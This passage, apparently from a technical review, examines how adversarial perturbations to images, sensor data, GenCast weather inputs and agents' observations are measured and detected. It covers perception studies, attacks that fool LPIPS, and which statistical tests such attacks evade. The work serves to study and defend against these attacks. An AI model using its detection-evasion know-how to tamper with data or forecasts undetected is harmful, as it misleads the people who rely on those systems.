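| Colour thumbnails, Euclidean distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Colour thumbnails, maximum change 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits by hand. For the thumbnails, an algorithm made the picture either more or less similar in structure to the original while keeping the distance fixed.

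The result is strong evidence that pictures at the same distance can look very different, but weaker evidence about small distances. On these thumbnails, a distance of 6 is an RMS change of 0.11, or 28 grey levels. Sharif and colleagues chose that limit by experiment because they found no published limit for invisible changes, and they accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits. They also stress that their results don't show that people could see the changes in earlier papers' adversarial pictures. Naming the object is also a coarse test, because people can notice changes to a picture of a dog that are far too small to stop them recognising the dog.

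### When people first notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change must be before people notice it. They had first surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used a p-norm. Half of the 27 used one because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that it matched human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

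A p-norm raises the absolute size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the sum of absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute change.

Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 values). Each press of an arrow key made a perturbation slightly stronger, and they stopped when they could just see a difference. They could step back to the original at any time. Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two came from standard attacks on an image classifier, Inception V3. The other eight moved a chosen set of values towards the middle of the range, one grey level per step.

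Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They excluded anyone who stopped before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these checks, which left 42 people.

Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same p-norm, whatever p is. People still noticed some of these perturbations at a smaller change than others, so they were not judging by a p-norm. When 288 red values scattered across the cat changed, the median participant noticed at 62 grey levels. When the 288 red values were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. Colour also mattered on the panda, where the median was 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels.

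People also noticed a change to a large square on the panda sooner than the same change to the whole picture, although every p-norm is larger for the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black and white fur.

The next table converts some of the medians to Euclidean distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Values changed | Median change noticed, in grey levels | Euclidean distance |
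|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Cat, 8 by 12 rectangle | 288 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat, red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat, scattered red values | 288 | 62 | 4.1 |
| Panda, 101 by 101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Cat, 101 by 101 square | 30,603 | 12 | 8.2 |
| Panda, whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 |

The last column varies ninefold on the panda alone. It would be roughly constant for each animal if Euclidean distance matched perception. On the macaw, people noticed one of the attacks at a distance of 4.1, an RMS change of only about 2 grey levels, and noticed the change to the whole picture at 17.3.

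Three other measures failed the same kind of test. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of pixel values into the other's, and it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Structural similarity (SSIM) also varied too much between perturbations. The third measure was the distance between the two pictures' 2,048 values in Inception V3's last hidden layer. Its median was 1.8 when people noticed scattered red values on the macaw and 13.6 when they noticed an attack. That comparison is a little unfair, because the attack was designed to disrupt that network.

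The p-norm with p = 3 had the smallest spread of the measures, though still a large one. Sen and colleagues put the measures on a common scale by dividing each by its value between the photograph and a black picture, and the ranking depends on that choice. The ranking therefore doesn't seem a strong reason to switch from p = 2 to p = 3.

The study used only three photographs, and the participants had seen the originals. Someone who never sees the original would probably miss much larger changes.

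### How structural similarity works

SSIM compares small patches from the same place in two pictures. If μ is the mean of a patch, σ its standard deviation and σ₁₂ the covariance between the two patches, the score is

SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] × [σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)]

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The usual formula adds small constants so that it never divides by a number close to zero. The patch moves across the picture pixel by pixel, and the average score is the SSIM of the whole picture, which is 1 when the two pictures are identical.

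Suppose a patch of sky has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and a patch of grass has one of 40. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives an MSE of 100 in both. Without the constants, SSIM is 2σ²/(2σ² + 100), which is 0.07 for the sky and 0.97 for the grass. The constants would raise the sky's score considerably, but not to the level of the grass. Brightening a patch from a mean of 120 to 130 also gives an MSE of 100, but an SSIM of 0.997. The SSIM scores match what people see much better than the MSE does.

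SSIM handles shifts badly, however. It still ranks the two changes to the striped picture correctly, with a score of 0.5 after the one-pixel shift and 0 after the grey paint. But if the stripes are only one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white everywhere and SSIM drops to −1, the lowest possible score. Wang and Bovik acknowledge this weakness and describe a variant, CW-SSIM, which compares wavelet coefficients (measures of local detail at several scales). A small shift changes the phase of neighbouring coefficients consistently, and CW-SSIM doesn't penalise this, so the shifted Einstein picture scores 0.933.

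Two images with a high SSIM can also differ in content. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the SSIM between the two versions was 0.95. The SSIM between the original and a noisy copy was only 0.87.

### Distances learned from human judgements

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It compares the activations that two pictures produce in a network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs.

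LPIPS compares two pictures using activations from several of the network's layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that channel, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. For example, with two channels and weights of 1, activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which contribute 0.08. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) contribute nothing, because rescaling makes them identical. LPIPS is therefore a squared Euclidean distance between rescaled, weighted activations instead of between pixels.

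The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In most, a person chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. Guessing would match people's choices half the time, and people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Euclidean distance matched their choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Distances from three trained networks matched 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, even before the weights were adjusted.

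SSIM did no better than Euclidean distance on this collection, despite its success in the Einstein example. The distortions included shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. Euclidean distance scored a little over halfway between guessing and the rate at which people agree with one another.

A measure that relies on a neural network can itself be attacked. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered patches by at most 8/255 per value and then repeated the test of which patch was closer. For distortions made by neural networks, the measure's agreement with people fell from 83.5% to 68–70%.

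They also searched for changes of at most 0.05 per value that made LPIPS as large as possible. For nearly all the photographs, LPIPS rose above 0.5, a level at which earlier work had found visible differences. They consider changes of 0.05 nearly imperceptible. Changes of that size are about 13 grey levels and may be easier to notice than they suggest, but the pictures plainly still show the same thing.

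They trained their own version, R-LPIPS, on attacked patches as well as clean ones. Under the attack on patches, its judgments matched people's about 74% to 75% of the time on the same distortions, so the training recovered only part of the lost agreement. Its values stayed low for the photographs that had fooled LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) takes a related approach with CLIP, a pretrained image model, and finds that robust versions give better similarity measures that are also harder to fool.

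An attacker who uses LPIPS as the distance penalty can exploit its weaknesses, so a low LPIPS score for the resulting image is weaker evidence that it looks like the original than the same score for a blurred photograph.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that the usual limits on maximum change are close to the point where people start to notice a difference. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests a method that alters photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's likeness. Volunteers compared 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each limit, and identified the altered one 35% of the time at 4/255, 61% at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. Guessing would give 50%, more than the 35% at the lowest limit, so volunteers were presumably also allowed to answer that they saw no difference.

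*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that take both pictures and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one. They identified 42% of the altered pictures at a limit of 16 grey levels and 27% at a limit of 8. Both rates are well below the 88% for faces at a limit of 16, perhaps because participants did not see the original alongside, though the attacks and pictures also differed. These rates also need to be compared with the rate of false alarms, where clean pictures were labelled as altered, which rose at the smaller limit.

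The same paper compares four attacks, all with a limit of 16. Participants saw ten pictures from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were altered and participants had to choose half of them, so the percentages only rank the attacks. Even so, they show that some perturbations are much easier to see than others within the same limit.

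The largest of these studies concerns attacks with no limit on pixel distance. These attacks rely on the second claim being false: pictures can look the same without being close. If people accept a wall in any of several colours, an attacker could recolour it without anyone noticing, even though the new picture is a large pixel distance from the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) supports this with a user study. Given an original and a recoloured picture, people preferred the recoloured one 44% of the time even at large distances, close to the 50% that would mean no preference. For ordinary pixel noise with a similar maximum change, the figure was 33%.

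In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested that recolouring method and five others on 346 people. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2, and none of the six came close. The recoloured photographs averaged −1.67 and the real ones 0.92. The attack that did best on this test averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real photographs, and it fooled the target network only 8% of the time.

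Part of the disagreement with the 2019 results may come from the target, a network trained to resist attacks, which probably took cruder changes to fool. The questions also differed, which matters because people can like a recoloured picture and still suspect that someone has edited it. Small shifts already refute the second claim, and the SCOOTER results don't change that, but they do show that removing the limit on distance doesn't make an attack look natural.

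Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 automatic measures that use the original picture. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation with human ratings above 0.3, and the correlation was near zero for three of the six attacks.

Some newer papers word their claims more carefully. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 0.006 for resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. It doesn't claim that the perturbations are invisible, and notes that close inspection reveals them in a minority of pictures. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It presents these values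 as measurements of distortion and doesn't call any of the perturbations imperceptible.

### Why Euclidean distance is still useful

Wang and Bovik list several advantages of the MSE, most of which also apply to Euclidean distance. The MSE takes little computation and has no settings to adjust. Different laboratories get the same value for the same pair of images, whereas an LPIPS value depends on the network used to compute it. The squared version is convenient to optimise because it is convex and has a simple gradient. Similarly, Tanay and Griffin chose Euclidean distance because the most effective small step is then in the direction of the gradient.

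Euclidean distance is also useful in proofs. It obeys the triangle inequality, so two altered pictures that are each within r of the original are within 2r of each other. Rotating the coordinate system or applying a suitably scaled Fourier transform does not change it. The guarantee that Kumar and colleagues proved for agents under Gaussian noise depends on this symmetry, because such noise is equally likely in every direction. To prove a guarantee in terms of LPIPS, one would first have to account for the behaviour of the network that computes it.

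A small enough distance does guarantee that people see no difference. For any picture and any n, if the distance is below 1/510, or about 0.002, every value moves by less than half a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits restores the original picture exactly.

There is also some evidence at larger distances. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, many participants never noticed when a single red value changed by 128 grey levels, a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over the whole photograph, the same distance would be a quarter of a grey level per value. The smallest median in the table above is 2.1. It is therefore plausible that a perturbation at a distance of 0.5 would be invisible on a photograph of that size, even though participants could compare it with the original. At a distance of 5, visibility would depend on the perturbation.

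Euclidean distance is also a good guide to how visible a change is when the picture and the kind of change stay the same. The results for faces suggest that stronger noise of the same pattern on the same picture is easier to see. Distance is least reliable for comparing a rotation with noise, or noise on a face with noise on a hedge.

### Models that ignore changes that matter

A standard robustness test counts every change in a model's answer within the distance limit as an error. If the limit also includes pictures whose correct answer has changed, a model can pass the test by wrongly keeping its original answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more prone to this kind of error than undefended ones.

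*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why no choice of limit avoids the problem. A limit large enough to include every harmless change may also include some that alter the meaning, and a model trained to resist every change within the limit has to ignore both kinds. A smaller limit leaves out some harmless changes. A better distance would put every harmless change closer than every meaningful one, but anyone who had such a distance could classify any picture by finding the nearest labelled example, so designing it is as hard as solving the original task.

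The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. An algorithm took a digit, found a similar one with a different label, and made the first more like the second without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the algorithm's alterations and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

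One of the models they tested had been mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's 100 digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the limit.

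Few people would call 0.4 of the range a small change, so this experiment is mostly evidence against large limits. But even models trained against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel matched the new labels less often than an undefended model did, and models trained with larger limits disagreed with people more.

Tramèr and colleagues expect similar trouble with photographs once models become robust at larger distances. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch looking unchanged. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that size would still label the pineapple a goldfinch.

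Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones brought the models' judgements closer to people's. This training teaches a model which changes are harmless, information that a limit on distance doesn't contain. But models trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

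## When squared distance measures detectability

A defender can also detect tampering by using a statistical test to compare incoming observations with a model of normal data. In one simple model, each value is a true quantity plus random measurement noise, and the sum of squared errors measures exactly how easy it is to tell altered data from clean data. This model suits sensors better than pictures.

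A thermometer is in a room that the defender knows to be at 20 degrees. Its readings are normally distributed around 20 with a standard deviation, σ, of 1 degree. If an attacker adds 1 degree to every reading, they are distributed around 21 instead. A reading of 20.5 is equally likely with or without tampering. A reading of 21.5 is 1.5 degrees from the clean average and 0.5 from the altered one, so the log-likelihood ratio is (1.5² − 0.5²) / 2 = 1 in favour of tampering.

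The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over altered readings. For a value that the attacker shifts by dᵢ, the average is dᵢ²/(2σ²), or 0.5 for the thermometer. If the noise in each value is independent of the rest, the logarithms add up:

KL divergence = (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (2σ²) = squared error sum / (2σ²)

*Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio across datasets. For a fixed shift, the ratio is normally distributed with mean +KL if the shift is present and −KL if it is absent, and its variance is 2 × KL either way. The two means are therefore √(2 × KL) standard deviations apart. This separation, called the signal, equals the Euclidean distance divided by σ and determines how well the best possible test can do. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that test detects a fraction Φ(signal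 − 1.645) of altered observations, where Φ is the normal distribution function.

| Euclidean distance / σ | KL divergence | Share caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% |

Samandar and colleagues work in cosmology, where some researchers treat a KL divergence of 1 as the threshold of detectability. That value doesn't follow from the formula. For a fixed shift in Gaussian noise with a KL divergence of 1, the best test at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 41% of cases.

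### Adding up over values and time steps

Suppose the RMS change is a tenth of σ, so that the MSE is 1% of the noise variance. With four sensors, the Euclidean distance is 0.2σ and the best test detects 7% of altered observations. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the distance is 2.8σ and the test detects 88%. With 28,224 values, the distance is 16.8σ and the test detects practically all altered observations. The MSE is the same in all three cases, so the reader also needs to know n to judge how detectable a perturbation is.

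Squared distances add across time steps in the same way if the noise is independent at each step. If an attacker shifts the four sensor readings by a combined distance of 0.2σ at each step, the total distance after 100 steps is 2σ, and the share of attacks caught rises from 7% with one step to 64% with all 100. If the sensors have an unknown constant error, more readings don't help the defender distinguish that error from a constant shift.

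Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for game-playing agents depends on the same ratio of distance to noise. If an attack within the budget could push the win rate below the guaranteed level, then watching whether the agent wins would reveal tampering better than the best possible test, which is a contradiction. (Their proof also covers attackers who adapt the perturbation as the game goes on.)

### Sensors with different units and different noise

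If some sensors are noisier than others, each change has to be measured against the standard deviation of its own sensor:

KL divergence = ½ × (d₁²/σ₁² + … + dₙ²/σₙ²)

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two directions that have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A one-unit shift has the same Euclidean distance in both directions, but it produces a KL divergence of 0.005 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

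Raw units can also make squared distance misleading. Suppose a weather station's thermometer has noise of 1 kelvin and its barometer has noise of 100 pascals. One attacker raises the temperature by 3 kelvin, and another raises the pressure by 30 pascals.

| Measure | Temperature raised by 3 K | Pressure raised by 30 Pa |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, with pressure in pascals | 3 | 30 |
| Distance, with pressure in kilopascals | 3 | 0.03 |
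| Distance in standard deviations of the noise | 3 | 0.3 |
| KL divergence | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Share caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 91% | 9% |

The pressure change is far harder to detect than the temperature change, yet it looks ten times as large in pascals and a hundredth as large in kilopascals. Only comparing the changes in units of noise gives the same result whichever units they were measured in.

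The noise in different sensors may also be correlated. Two thermometers in the same box may drift up and down together. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the correlation is 0.9. Raising both readings by 1 degree looks like ordinary drift, but raising one by 1 degree and lowering the other by 1 degree makes them disagree by 2 degrees, which rarely happens by chance. Both changes move the readings the same Euclidean distance, 1.41.

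The Mahalanobis distance, √(dᵀC⁻¹d), accounts for correlation through C, the covariance matrix of the noise. The KL divergence is half the square of this distance. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 when both thermometer readings rise and 4.47 when they move in opposite directions. The best test detects the shared rise 27% of the time and the opposite changes 99.8% of the time. If the noise is independent with the same variance everywhere, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance divided by σ.

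### When the defender doesn't know what to look for

The best test requires the defender to know the perturbation. This test, called a matched filter, multiplies each value's deviation from normal by the corresponding dᵢ and adds up the results. The random deviations mostly cancel, while those the attacker caused all increase the sum.

A defender who has only a list of candidate perturbations can test for each one, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 unrelated candidates and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test must be so strict that it detects a perturbation at a distance of 4σ only about 54% of the time, compared with 99% for a single candidate. Samandar and colleagues stress this drawback of searching, and conclude that a KL divergence for one fixed comparison doesn't give the detection rate of a search.

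If the defender considers every possible perturbation, the best match is always the observed deviation itself, including the noise. The defender can then test only whether the total squared deviation is larger than usual. Statisticians call this the chi-square test for variance.

Its signal is easy to derive. Divide each clean value's deviation by σ and square it. The result has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum over n independent values has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). A perturbation raises the average sum by the squared error sum divided by σ². If r is the relative variance increase, meaning the MSE divided by σ², the rise is n × r, and the signal in standard deviations is

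n × r / √(2n) = r × √(n/2)

A matched filter's signal is √(n × r), which is √(2/r) times the variance test's signal. For an MSE of 1% of the noise variance, that factor is 14. The variance test's signal can also be written as (distance/σ)² / √(2n), so a perturbation at a Euclidean distance of 4σ gives a signal of 0.40 for 784 values and only 0.067 for 28,224. In the larger case, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the variance test catches about 6% of attacks, which is barely better than flagging observations at random, while the matched filter still catches 99%.

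### Why the variance test can fail as n grows

If a linear model's weight vector v stays the same length as the number of observation components n grows, the effect of the best perturbation depends on its Euclidean distance, so an attacker can shrink the RMS change in proportion to 1/√n and still have the same effect. The relative variance increase then falls as 1/n. The signal is this increase multiplied by √(n/2), so it falls as 1/√n.

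This depends on how the weights change as n grows. The table starts with a perturbation at a distance of 4σ on a 28 by 28 digit (n = 784), where the variance test has a signal of 0.40. It then increases n to 12,288 while holding the effect on the model constant.

| What happens to the weights as n grows | Distance / σ (the matched filter's signal) | Signal of the variance test |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight keeps its size | 1.0 | 0.007 |
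| v keeps its length | 4 | 0.10 |
| Each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n | 15.8 | 1.6 |

In the last row, where pixels are copied, the attacker becomes easier to detect. So high dimension alone doesn't hide an attack from a variance test. It helps hide the attack only if the model also becomes more sensitive to small coordinated changes.

### What the formulas assume

The exact result requires Gaussian noise of known variance, a known clean average, and a fixed perturbation that the attacker chooses without seeing the noise. If the perturbation is correlated with the noise, the total variance can rise by more or less than the formula predicts, or fall.

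*Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) notes that, among noise distributions with the same covariance, the Gaussian makes small shifts hardest to detect. So if the noise is not Gaussian but the defender knows its shape, the best test for a small known shift should still do at least about as well as the formula predicts.

There has to be some noise, though. Many background pixels in an Atari game have exactly the same value in every frame, so a program that checks them can detect any change, however small. This matches the formula, in which the KL divergence grows without limit as σ goes to zero. σ also has to include everything the defender is unsure about, not only the instrument's error. If the true temperature is unknown and varies by 10 degrees from day to day, an added degree is hard to detect even with a perfect thermometer.

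### A test on weather forecasts

Weather data fit the model fairly well, because meteorologists commonly treat errors in weather data as Gaussian. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a forecasting model from Google. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from two recent ones, and repeats this to forecast further ahead. Each state covers 65,160 points on a global grid and contains over 5 million values for variables such as temperature, wind and pressure.

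The states come from data assimilation, which combines measurements with a short forecast from earlier data. The difference between that forecast and the final state is called the background error, and Imgrund and colleagues used it to measure natural noise. For each variable, they required the perturbation to average zero over the grid and capped its standard deviation at a small fraction of the background error. Because the mean is zero, the standard deviation equals the RMS change, so the cap limits each variable's MSE relative to its noise. This avoids the problem of comparing pascals with kelvin but does not account for correlations between grid points.

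The zero-mean rule is important because it excludes perturbations that the RMS limit allows but a very simple test would catch. If the RMS change of a variable is 5% of σ and every grid point moves in the same direction, the grid average moves by about 13 times its standard error, assuming independent errors. The same RMS limit would also allow one grid point to change by almost 13σ if the others stayed put, but the range checks that forecasting centres already run should catch that.

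The attacks targeted 100 sites drawn at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres, at random times in 2022, and altered the data two days before the target time. An attack counted as fabricating extreme weather if it moved the forecast past a threshold based on the top 1% of historical deviations. Crossing that threshold took an average noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and under 0.05% for precipitation. At the maximum increase of 0.25%, the forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 degrees, and the rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours.

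The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. But small changes to the input can still produce a conspicuous forecast. When the attack hid the 2006 European heat wave, the forecast temperature around the North Sea dropped to between 5 and 10 degrees, which a forecaster would surely question in summer.

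### What the 0.25% refers to

Imgrund and colleagues define their limit, ε, as the standard deviation of the added noise, but elsewhere they describe 0.25% as an "increase in noise". These quantities are very different because the variances of independent noises add. The table gives three interpretations and, for each, the signal of a variance test on 5 million independent values.

| What the 0.25% describes | Added noise, as a share of σ | Relative variance increase, r | Signal of the variance test |
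|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the added noise | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.01 |
| The rise in total variance | 5% | 0.25% | 4.0 |
| The rise in total standard deviation | 7.1% | 0.5% | 7.9 |

The 0.25% cannot be the size of the added noise, because a variance test would then flag any perturbation within the limit about as often as it flags clean data. The test flagged an earlier attack, DP-Attacker, 46% of the time, although that attack reached the temperature threshold within the limit on average. It flagged the new attack on precipitation 0.2% of the time.

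The 0.25% must therefore mean a rise in total noise, and a rise in variance seems to fit the results best. If so, the added noise is up to 5% of the natural standard deviation, 20 times what a literal reading of the definition suggests. That is still small, but comparing it with another attack's RMS change requires the 5% figure.

The paper's abstract also says the perturbations change less than 0.1% of the measurements. The 0.1% figure seems to be the noise increase again, since the limit doesn't restrict how many grid values may change.

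### How the variance test performed

Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the noise variance is constant and that the defender knows it exactly. They calculated how often a chi-square test would flag each attack at the smallest noise level that fabricates extreme weather. For comparison, they ran two earlier methods, AdvDM from work on image generators and DP-Attacker from work on robot policies. If an attack couldn't reach the threshold within the 0.25% limit, they extrapolated beyond the limit.

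| Method | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

Comparing attacks at equal effect is sensible because a weaker attack needs more noise to produce the same forecast, and the extra noise makes it easier to detect.

The percentages depend on the false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't state. If all the tests used the same rate, it can't be above 0.2%, because a test for higher variance flags noisier data at least as often as clean data. A rate of 0.1% fits the results well. With 5 million values, a variance increase of 0.08% has a signal of 1.3, which a test at that rate would catch 3.4% of the time, close to the reported 3%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch it about 35% of the time, but with two forecasts a day it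 would also raise about 36 false alarms a year, which may be too many for a forecasting centre.

In practice the variance test would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The measured variance of 5 million values fluctuates by about 0.06% by chance, so the defender would have to know the true variance to within a few hundredths of a per cent to notice a rise of 0.08%. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the real variance changes and that nobody knows it that precisely. Errors at neighbouring grid points also tend to be similar, so there are effectively far fewer than 5 million independent values.

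But the "best-case scenario" assumes only that the defender knows the noise, not that they use the best test. A variance increase of 0.08% over 5 million values is a Euclidean distance of 63σ. If the errors were independent and the defender knew the perturbation, a matched filter would detect it at 63 standard deviations and practically never miss it. No defender will know the perturbation exactly, but GenCast is publicly available, so a defender could compute which changes would produce a false storm over a given city and look for those. A guess that matched only a tenth of the perturbation's length would still give a signal of about 6 standard deviations under the same assumptions. The study didn't test such a detector, and correlated errors might defeat it. Its results support the claim that a variance test would miss the attack, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the perturbations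 are "statistically indistinguishable from natural noise".

### Limitations, defences and replies

The attack needs the model's weights. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an attacker without them could make only one query every 12 hours, so 1,000 queries would take 500 days, and they consider 1,000 few for such an attack. The attacker could train a copy of the model on its forecasts, but that would also take a long time. Forecasting centres update their forecasts continuously, so the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation. The experiments altered the assimilated grid directly, whereas a real attacker would control only some of the measurements that go into it, perhaps those of one satellite out of about 100. Whether such a finely tuned perturbation would survive assimilation is probably the largest open question about the attack.

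Forecasters could check extreme forecasts against a conventional physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues object that this would miss attacks that hide extreme events, because calm forecasts wouldn't be checked, and that a disagreement between the models wouldn't prove an attack. They expect adversarial training to require too much computation or to make forecasts less accurate. Better detectors might look for violations of the physical relationships between variables, which the attack doesn't enforce, but natural measurement errors violate them too. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasting unless the data sources are fully trustworthy.

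Later studies have developed attacks more than defences. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also finds AI weather models highly vulnerable to small changes in their starting data, and *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) targets predicted tropical cyclone tracks. In a conference abstract, Froelich and Engelke (2026) discuss attacks on versions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, and draw on research that links adversarial examples to neural networks' preference for broad patterns over fine detail. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast itself to generate physically plausible perturbations, which could make checks for physical inconsistency less effective.

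Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) are more reassuring. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for a European Union programme and reviewed by two staff members of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, they write that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that they would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. They are arguing about how likely an attack is, and don't dispute that a small perturbation could work. They still recommend training on adversarial examples, monitoring continuously for anomalies, and hiring people to attack the system as a test, partly because the mere possibility of manipulation could erode trust in forecasts.

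## Stealth over time and in the agent's behaviour

Unlike a weather model, an agent acts, and its next observation should show the effect of its action. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention a well-known trick in which attackers feed old footage into a surveillance system. Every frame is a genuine picture of the room, so checking frames one at a time reveals nothing wrong, however much the room has changed since. A guard who only watches may not notice either. But an agent that turns the camera and sees the picture stay still has good evidence of tampering.

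### Close at every step, but wrong as a sequence

A sequence of false observations can also break the laws of motion even if each one is close to the true observation. Suppose a ball rolls forward by 1 unit per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its starting position has a standard deviation of 5. An agent reads the position 101 times, and an attacker falsifies the readings in one of three ways.

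| Change to the readings | Largest change | Euclidean distance over the run | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low in turn | 0.1 | 1.0 | 800 |
| An error that grows by 0.01 per step | 1 | 5.8 | 2 |
| A constant error of 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |

A defender who knows how the ball rolls can predict each reading from the one before, so the evidence comes from how much the error changes between steps. In the first row, the error changes by 0.2, or four standard deviations, at each step, which adds 0.2² / (2 × 0.05²) = 8 to the KL divergence. In the second row, each step adds 0.02. In the third row, the error never changes, so only the starting position provides evidence.

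The first alteration has the smallest distance by every measure, but the defender would notice it almost immediately. The third has ten times the distance over the run, yet the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch it only 7% of the time. The best such test would catch the slow drift 64% of the time.

### Trajectory KL divergence

Franzmeyer and colleagues define the detectability of an attack by comparing whole runs, or trajectories. A trajectory is the full list of the victim's observations and actions in one episode. Their measure is

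KL divergence = average over clean runs of log [ P(run without the attack) / P(run under the attack) ]

The probability of a clean run is the probability of the first observation multiplied, for every step, by the probabilities of the action and of the observation that follows. The victim uses the same policy whether or not it is attacked, so the action probabilities cancel when attacked and clean runs are compared. An action therefore affects this measure only by determining what the agent should see next.

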